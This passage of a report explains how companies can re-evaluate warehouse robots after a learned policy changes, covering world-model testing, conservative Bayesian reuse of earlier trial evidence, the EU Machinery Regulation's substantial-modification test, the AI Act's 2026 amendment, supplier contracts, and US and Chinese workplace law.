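A world model's settings also affect how reliable its test results are. World models generate each image in several steps, and running fewer steps saves time. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that some models, when run with only two steps, no longer agreed with real results or ranked three policies correctly. An operator should record the world model's version and settings with each test result, and check that version and those settings against real trials before relying on them. A new gripper needs particular care if the training videos never showed it.

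World models seem useful for deciding which of the 30 new configurations to test first, but they can't yet replace the real-world trials needed to support a safety claim.

### Reusing earlier evidence

When the warehouse company installs policy 5, it may already have months of results from policy 4 lifting crates. Under the strict rule in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if the testers used the same version of the software. Using results from an older version requires a further assumption about how the two versions compare.

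Statisticians at City St George's, University of London have developed ways to assess how a self-driving vehicle's safe driving before a change could support a claim about the improved vehicle. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) studied this question, and *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) added the assessor's prior confidence that the system has no faults.

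*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states a limited belief, such as being 80% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Many sets of more detailed beliefs would fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose the company is 95% sure that policy 4 fails in at most 0.1% of lifts, and its engineers are 90% sure that policy 5 is no worse. It can then be at least 85% sure that policy 5 also meets the 0.1% limit, since 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85. It wants to be 95% sure that policy 5 fails in no more than 1% of lifts. If θ is the starting belief of 0.85, then after *n* new lifts without a failure its confidence is at least

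θ × 0.999^n / [θ × 0.999^n + (1 − θ) × 0.99^n]

This assumes the worst in both cases. If the starting belief is right, policy 5 fails in exactly 0.1% of lifts. If that belief is wrong, policy 5 fails in only slightly more than 1% of lifts, which makes the problem hard to detect.

| Confidence that policy 5 is no worse | Starting belief | New lifts needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 134 |
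| 75% | 70% | 232 |
| 60% | 55% | 304 |

With 90% confidence, the company needs fewer than half of the original 299 lifts. For the five configurations that cover policy 5's new pairs, testing would fall from about 50 robot-hours to 22. With 60% confidence, the method saves no testing because it makes pessimistic assumptions about everything the engineers haven't stated.

If the engineers are wrong, the shorter test is less likely to reveal it. A policy that fails in 2% of lifts has about a 7% chance of getting through 134 lifts without a failure, compared with 0.2% for 299. The engineers therefore need a good reason to believe that the new version is no worse. A lower speed limit might be one, but retraining isn't, given how much Qin and colleagues' results varied with the random seed.

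*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a similar assumption when the surroundings change instead of the software, such as when a vehicle tested in autumn and winter starts driving in spring and summer. The assessor has to judge that the chance of failure in each situation is no higher than before. A warehouse operator could use the same reasoning to move a tested configuration to a site with wider aisles and lighter crates, but not to a busier site.

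The older records must also be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether a self-driving vehicle should intervene. It can make two kinds of error, intervening when there is no danger and failing to intervene when there is. They found that if a log counts errors without separating the two kinds, an assessor can dangerously overestimate the monitor's reliability, even when trying to use the data cautiously.

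Some errors are also hard to identify afterwards. If a robot stops and nobody gets hurt, the log doesn't show whether it needed to stop. Salako and Muhammad recommend using the data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, although the answer depends on the model used. They also point out that one decision often affects the next, so the usual assumption of independent trials is only approximate. A robot that checks for people ten times a second makes 600 decisions while one person stands beside it for a minute, and those decisions are much weaker evidence than 600 encounters with different people.

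## Who must re-evaluate a changed robot under the law

Someone has to decide that a new combination needs testing, pay for the trials and take responsibility for the result. Suppose the warehouse company buys robots from a manufacturer and installs a parcel-sorting policy from a third company. Each supplier has tested its own product, but nobody has tested the two together.

In the EU, who must re-evaluate a changed robot will depend mainly on what extra protection the robot needs, not on how much of its software is new. The warehouse company may have to take on the manufacturer's legal duties, or it may have only an employer's ordinary duties. The policy supplier may have no duties under machinery law. Workplace law in the United States and China places most of the burden on the employer.

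### The EU test for a substantial modification

The EU's Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for machines that companies sell or first use in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Under the directive, a substantial modification could require a new CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. The directive gave little guidance on which changes were substantial, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. Manufacturers, safety experts and integrators (companies that build robots into working installations) had to judge for themselves.

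The new law contains a definition. Under the official consolidated text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), a change is a substantial modification only if all of these are true:

1. Someone changes the machine by physical or digital means.
2. The change comes after the machine's sale or first use.
3. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
4. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
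5. That hazard or risk requires either a new guard or protective device that makes it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The parcel policy is a digital change to a robot already in use. Whether it meets the other conditions depends on what the robot does with it:

| Effect of the parcel policy | Protection needed | Substantial modification? |
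|---|---|---|
| The arm keeps to its old speeds and workspace, and no risk increases | None | No |
| The robot drops parcels more often | Retraining the policy | Probably not |
| The arm reaches into an aisle where people walk | A light curtain connected to the safety controller | Yes, if the manufacturer did not foresee the change |
| The robot lifts heavy parcels so high that it could tip over | A wider base | Yes, if the manufacturer did not foresee the change |
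| The arm reaches into the aisle in a way the manufacturer planned for | A light curtain that the manufacturer specified | No |

The robot that drops more parcels shows a weakness in the definition. The new policy has made it more dangerous, but the fix is better software rather than a guard or a wider base, so the change seems to fall outside the definition even though a falling parcel could break someone's foot.

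The company would still have duties as an employer under Directive 2009/104/EC, a separate EU law on work equipment. Employers must provide equipment that workers can use safely. If deterioration could make the equipment dangerous, they must also have competent people inspect it after events such as modification work. So the company can't ignore the dropped parcels, but it doesn't have to repeat the manufacturer's assessment of the robot.

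### What counts as a foreseen change

A manufacturer can make a change less likely to count as substantial by planning for it. It might approve one outside policy by version and hash, or allow any policy that runs behind the robot's safety layer. The definition does not specify how precise the plan must be.

A very broad plan would be risky for the manufacturer, because the regulation requires protective measures that aim to eliminate risk throughout a machine's foreseeable lifetime, including foreseen digital modifications. A manufacturer that allows every policy should therefore have evidence that the robot stays safe with every policy. Such a plan resembles the change control plan for a medical device, except that no authority has to approve the list of changes for an ordinary robot.

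The definition also leaves open when the manufacturer must have planned the change. A manufacturer that releases a new policy two years after selling the robot could argue that it planned the change, since it wrote the update. If that were enough, the definition would exclude most official updates, however large. The manufacturer would still have to correct or recall a robot it had reason to believe no longer met the requirements.

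Official guidance may settle some of these points. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2026), which is drafting a guide to the regulation, reported "slow progress" on substantial modification after two meetings. The European Commission confirmed in the draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) that the guide will not be binding, so a court could read the definition differently.

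Robots placed on the EU market before 20 January 2027 remain subject to the 2006 directive, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). But the new regulation's rule on people who modify machines has no exception for older machines. If the warehouse company substantially modifies a 2025 robot in March 2027, it would apparently have to meet the new requirements.

### When the operator becomes the manufacturer

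Under Article 18, a company that carries out a substantial modification legally becomes the manufacturer. The warehouse company would have to assess the risks of the changed robot, prepare technical documentation, complete a conformity assessment and declare on its sole responsibility that the robot complies. It would have to keep the documents for at least ten years. If it later found that the robot was dangerous and did not comply, it would have to correct the problem and inform the authorities immediately.

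These duties may cover only part of an installation. If the robot works on a line with conveyors and the change affects only the robot's safety, the company takes on the duties for the robot alone. A private person who modifies a robot at home for personal use is exempt.

A company that resells robots faces a stricter test. Under Article 17, an importer or distributor takes on the manufacturer's duties if it modifies a product in a way that *might* affect compliance, whether or not the change calls for a new guard. If a dealer installed the parcel policy before selling the robot to the warehouse, the dealer could become the manufacturer, even though the warehouse could make the same change without becoming one.

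| Company | When it has a manufacturer's duties |
|---|---|
| Robot manufacturer | When it sells the robot under its own name |
| Integrator | When it builds a complete machine from parts and sells it under its own name |
| Dealer | When it sells the robot under its own name, or changes it in a way that might affect compliance |
| Operator | When it substantially modifies the robot, or builds a machine for its own use |
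| Policy supplier | When it separately sells software that counts as a safety component, and then only for that component |

The regulation normally wouldn't cover the supplier's parcel-sorting policy, even though the policy controls the arm. It covers separately sold software only if the software is a safety component. Such software must have a safety function, its failure must endanger people, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary component in its place. The policy's purpose is to sort parcels rather than protect anyone, so it normally doesn't have a safety function. An add-on that detects people and stops the arm could qualify.

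Some robots arrive without any policy. A robot that lacks only the software for an application its manufacturer foresaw already counts as a complete machine, and the manufacturer must assess it before sale. A robot that can't yet perform any specific application may be "partly completed machinery". In that case, the company that turns it into a parcel sorter is its manufacturer from the start, and nobody has to show a substantial modification. The regulation doesn't cover machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, so some research humanoids may be exempt.

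### Who checks the operator's assessment

For most machines, the company that has the manufacturer's duties does the assessment itself. The regulation requires a risk assessment but does not specify a number of trials. If the warehouse company ran 299 parcel lifts without a failure, it would still have to explain why a failure rate below 1% was acceptable.

Stricter rules apply to some safety equipment, including devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions. A company can assess this equipment itself only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products. Harmonised standards are European standards that companies can follow to show compliance once the EU has published their references.

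A notified body must always take part if a system that ensures a safety function has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". A person detector that keeps learning while in use clearly fits the phrase, but it is less clear whether one with fixed weights does.

Even then, the notified body assesses only the embedded learned system, not the complete machine, under guidance in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). Suppose the warehouse company adds a learned person detector because the new parcel policy makes the arm reach into an aisle. The notified body would examine the detector, but the company would still have to show that the detector works with the policy, the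 arm and the layout of the aisle. Nobody outside the company would necessarily check for faults that appear only when these parts work together.

### What the robot must record

Annex III of the regulation, which lists the essential health and safety requirements, also requires machines to keep records of their software.

| Record | What it covers | How long |
|---|---|---|
| List of installed software | Software that the machine needs to operate safely | Available at all times |
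| Evidence of changes | Interventions in the software, and changes to the installed software or its configuration | No period stated |
| Tracing log | Data about interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale or first use | Five years after the upload |
| Decision record | Safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, in machines with self-evolving behaviour that can work with some autonomy | One year after collection |

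The regulation does not define "safety software". It does define a safety function, as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If safety software means software that performs such a function, the components of a typical robot would probably divide as follows:

| Component | Safety software? |
|---|---|
| Safety layer, including its limits | Yes |
| Learned detector that stops the arm when a person is near | Yes |
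| Balance controller of a humanoid | Yes, if the manufacturer relies on it to protect people from a fall |
| Parcel policy behind a separate safety layer | Probably not |
| Planner and its prompt | Probably not, unless the manufacturer relies on them for protection, for example through a rule against lifting crates over people |

If the warehouse company replaces the policy, the robot must therefore collect evidence of the change. Whether anyone must keep the policy's version number for five years is much less certain. A lawyer might argue that installing a policy is an "intervention" and so belongs in the tracing log. But the retention period runs from the upload of safety software, so the wording doesn't fit that argument well. After an accident three years later, an investigator might find the version of the safety layer but not of the policy that was moving the arm.

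A manifest and event log like robot W-317's would fill this gap, but the company would keep part of that record voluntarily.

Annex III also limits what the company may change to suit the new policy. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Operators may not alter settings if this could lead to a hazardous situation, and neither may the robot, even while it is learning. If the parcel policy works only with a higher speed limit, the company can't simply raise the limit. The annex also requires designers to pay particular attention to preventing a machine from dropping what it holds, so how a policy grips objects can affect compliance even if the policy isn't safety software.

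A European standard on these requirements, EN 50742, was due for publication in October 2026. Many industry groups had asked to delay the cybersecurity requirements, which include the record-keeping duties, but in April the European Commission did not foresee a delay. Companies may have only about three months after the standard is published before the duties apply.

### What the AI Act would have required

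The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has its own rules for changed systems that count as "high-risk" AI, a category that includes some AI in regulated products. A high-risk system must automatically log events throughout its life, and its provider and the company using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, and report serious incidents.

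The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification is broader than the one for machinery in an important respect. It covers a change that the provider did not plan in the initial conformity assessment if the change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose, whether or not the change calls for a new guard. If the parcel policy were a high-risk system and an update made it less accurate than the requirements allowed, the update could need a new assessment even if retraining were the only remedy.

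Because the law refers to the *initial* assessment, a provider also can't call its own update planned just because it wrote the new version. If a system continues to learn after sale, the provider can describe certain changes and their effects on performance in advance, and those changes then don't count as substantial.

### How the 2026 amendment moved robots out of these rules

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It delayed the rules for high-risk AI and also changed how they apply to machinery.

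| Subject | Before the amendment | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the AI Act, such as certain uses in employment | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | Rules apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | Rules apply from 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | The AI Act applies directly, alongside machinery law | The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 |

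Legislators moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of a list in the AI Act so that manufacturers would not have to meet two overlapping sets of rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that this move excludes machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations.

The Commission's new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, quality management, logging, log retention, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. But the list of rules to carry over omits the AI Act's requirement for a new assessment after a substantial modification, its duties for companies that use AI, and its rules on what suppliers must share. Unless the Commission goes further, whether the warehouse company has to assess its robot again will depend on the narrower machinery definition.

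The record-keeping duties already in the Machinery Regulation will apply from January 2027, but the new requirements may not apply until August 2028. Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act until the EU has standards on AI in machinery. Taylor Wessing (2026) warns that manufacturers must carry out risk assessments even before such standards exist, using current technical standards and taking account of the state of science and technology.

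It is also unclear which of a robot's AI models the new requirements will cover. The amendment's definition of a safety component excludes AI used solely for purposes unrelated to safety, such as automation or convenience, but still includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that moves a heavy arm near people seems to fit that description, although a manufacturer might argue that the safety layer prevents a failure from causing harm.

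For a system to count as high-risk, the product must also need a third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for learned systems that ensure safety functions, but not for an ordinary robot with a learned policy. The person detector is therefore much more likely than the parcel policy to count as high-risk.

The AI Act will still apply directly to some warehouse software. If the company's planner also assigned jobs to human workers based on their behaviour, it could fall under the Act's listed employment uses, whose rules apply from December 2027.

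### When a supplier withholds details or changes a model

To assess the changed robot, the warehouse company needs to know what it has installed, but the policy supplier may withhold details of the training data, known weaknesses or even exact versions as trade secrets.

The 2026 amendment strengthened the AI Act's rules on this problem. When another company takes over responsibility for a high-risk system, the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. Companies that supply models or components for high-risk systems must agree in writing what information and help they will provide. Breaches can lead to fines. Exceptions include providers that have clearly specified that their system is not to be turned into a high-risk one, and some open-source components.

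Because machinery is now in Section B, these rules don't directly help the buyer of a robot policy. The buyer can use them as a model for its contract, though. It could require the supplier to:

- identify every release by an exact version and hash;
- describe known limitations and failures;
- provide access for tests on the buyer's robots;
- give notice before changing anything;
- keep old versions available for investigations.

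A small operator may not have enough bargaining power to get all of this. If the supplier won't identify its versions, the operator should look for a different supplier for work near people. Separately, suppliers of general-purpose AI models must give documentation to companies that build systems on those models. That may help with a planner based on a large language model, but a policy made only for sorting parcels is unlikely to count as general-purpose.

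Article 18 places the manufacturer's duties on whoever "carries out" a substantial modification. If a supplier replaces a cloud-hosted planner and the robot then needs a new guard, the supplier may have carried out the modification. But the supplier may not know that its model controls a robot, and the warehouse company may not know that anything has changed.

The record-keeping duties don't solve this, because they refer to software installed on the machine. A model on someone else's server seems to fall outside that wording, so the operator has to rely on its contract with the supplier.

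### Confidential logs and robots that move between countries

Even a complete log may be hard for an outsider to obtain. Under the regulation, the five-year and one-year records are only for showing compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The regulation does not give an injured worker, an insurer or the robot's next owner a right to see them. Authorities must also protect trade secrets unless disclosure is in the public interest.

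A new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt, may also help. Under it, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence to an injured person who has presented a plausible claim. The operator should still secure access to the logs in its purchase contract, since the manufacturer may control the software needed to read them.

Moving a robot can bring it under different rules even if its configuration stays the same. The Machinery Regulation applies to the first use of a machine in the EU, so a robot that has worked in a US warehouse for two years would have to meet EU requirements when a company first used it in Germany. US test results could support the EU assessment but would not replace it.

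Moving a robot from Germany to France is easier. France cannot block a compliant robot for reasons the regulation covers, but it may have its own rules to protect the people who install or use it. The company would need to check those rules and repeat any tests that depended on the old site. If the robot leaves the EU, the company should keep a copy of its logs, because a German authority may later ask about the robot's time in Germany.

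### Rules in the United States and China

US law has no equivalent of the CE mark for workplace robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, the federal agency that enforces the act, applies this duty to robots, along with general rules such as those on machine guards and cutting off power during maintenance. Some states run their own programmes, which must be at least as effective as the federal one.

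If the warehouse were in Ohio, the operator would therefore be responsible for the robot's safety after installing the parcel policy, whether or not the change was "substantial". The duty is broad, with little guidance on how much to test. Employers must report a worker's death to OSHA within eight hours, and an amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission within 24 hours. A software update does not trigger these deadlines, and the rule doesn't require the employer to name the version that was running. The robotaxi recalls described earlier took place under vehicle safety law, which doesn't cover warehouse robots.

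China's Work Safety Law also places duties on the company that uses the equipment. A company that adopts new technology or equipment must understand its safety characteristics, take protective measures and train its workers. A learned policy from an outside supplier could reasonably count as new technology. Safety equipment must meet national or industry standards when a company installs, uses or modifies it, and the company must keep signed records of maintenance and testing. Companies may not falsify, hide or destroy data from protective equipment that directly affects safety.

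Chinese national standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, while those with the prefix GB/T are recommendations. One mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, covers software updates, but only for road vehicles. A warehouse operator could use its methods, or those of the UN vehicle rules, but would not have to.

### What the robot safety standards add

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and part 2 covers the installation in which it works, which roughly matches the division of work between manufacturer and integrator. An operator that later installs a different policy takes over some of the integrator's work, but may lack the integrator's experience in assessing risks.

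ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the United States, OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that employers recognise a hazard. In the EU, following a harmonised standard creates a presumption that a machine complies, but only for the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission reported in April 2026 that reviewers were checking about 670 existing machinery standards against the new regulation. It plans to add restrictions where necessary, particularly for new or updated requirements such as those on AI safety. Compliance with an older robot standard may therefore be little evidence that a robot running a new learned policy meets the regulation.

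A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance, including humanoids. The standard matters because cutting the power, a common way to make a machine safe, can make such a robot fall on someone. Until the standard is finished, a humanoid's manufacturer has to justify more of its own approach, and an operator that changes the policy has less to compare its assessment with.

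Experts also disagree about robots that work without a fence. A draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine risk assessment, would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocking guards aren't practical. France argued at the April meeting that this appears incompatible with the Machinery Regulation, which it reads as requiring physical barriers. Some participants replied that physical guards should not be the only acceptable solution, and most agreed that the draft needed better alignment with the law. The outcome could affect whether a robot with a new policy needs an added guard, and that need is part of the test for a substantial modification.

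### Enforcement

Article 18 does not apply until January 2027, so as of October 2026 no authority can have penalised an operator for breaching it. EU countries have until 20 October 2026 to notify the Commission of their penalties, which may include criminal penalties for serious breaches. Authorities can already act against unsafe machines that manufacturers sold under the old directive.

The first disputes may well concern companies that decided a change was not substantial and so prepared no new technical documentation or declaration for the modified robot. An authority that disagreed could order the company to correct this and, if the company failed to do so, have the robot withdrawn or recalled. The authority might hear about the change only after an accident, when the company has an obvious reason to defend its decision. A dated impact analysis, written before the robot went back to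 work and explaining why the parcel policy needed no new guard, would then be much more convincing than an explanation written afterwards.
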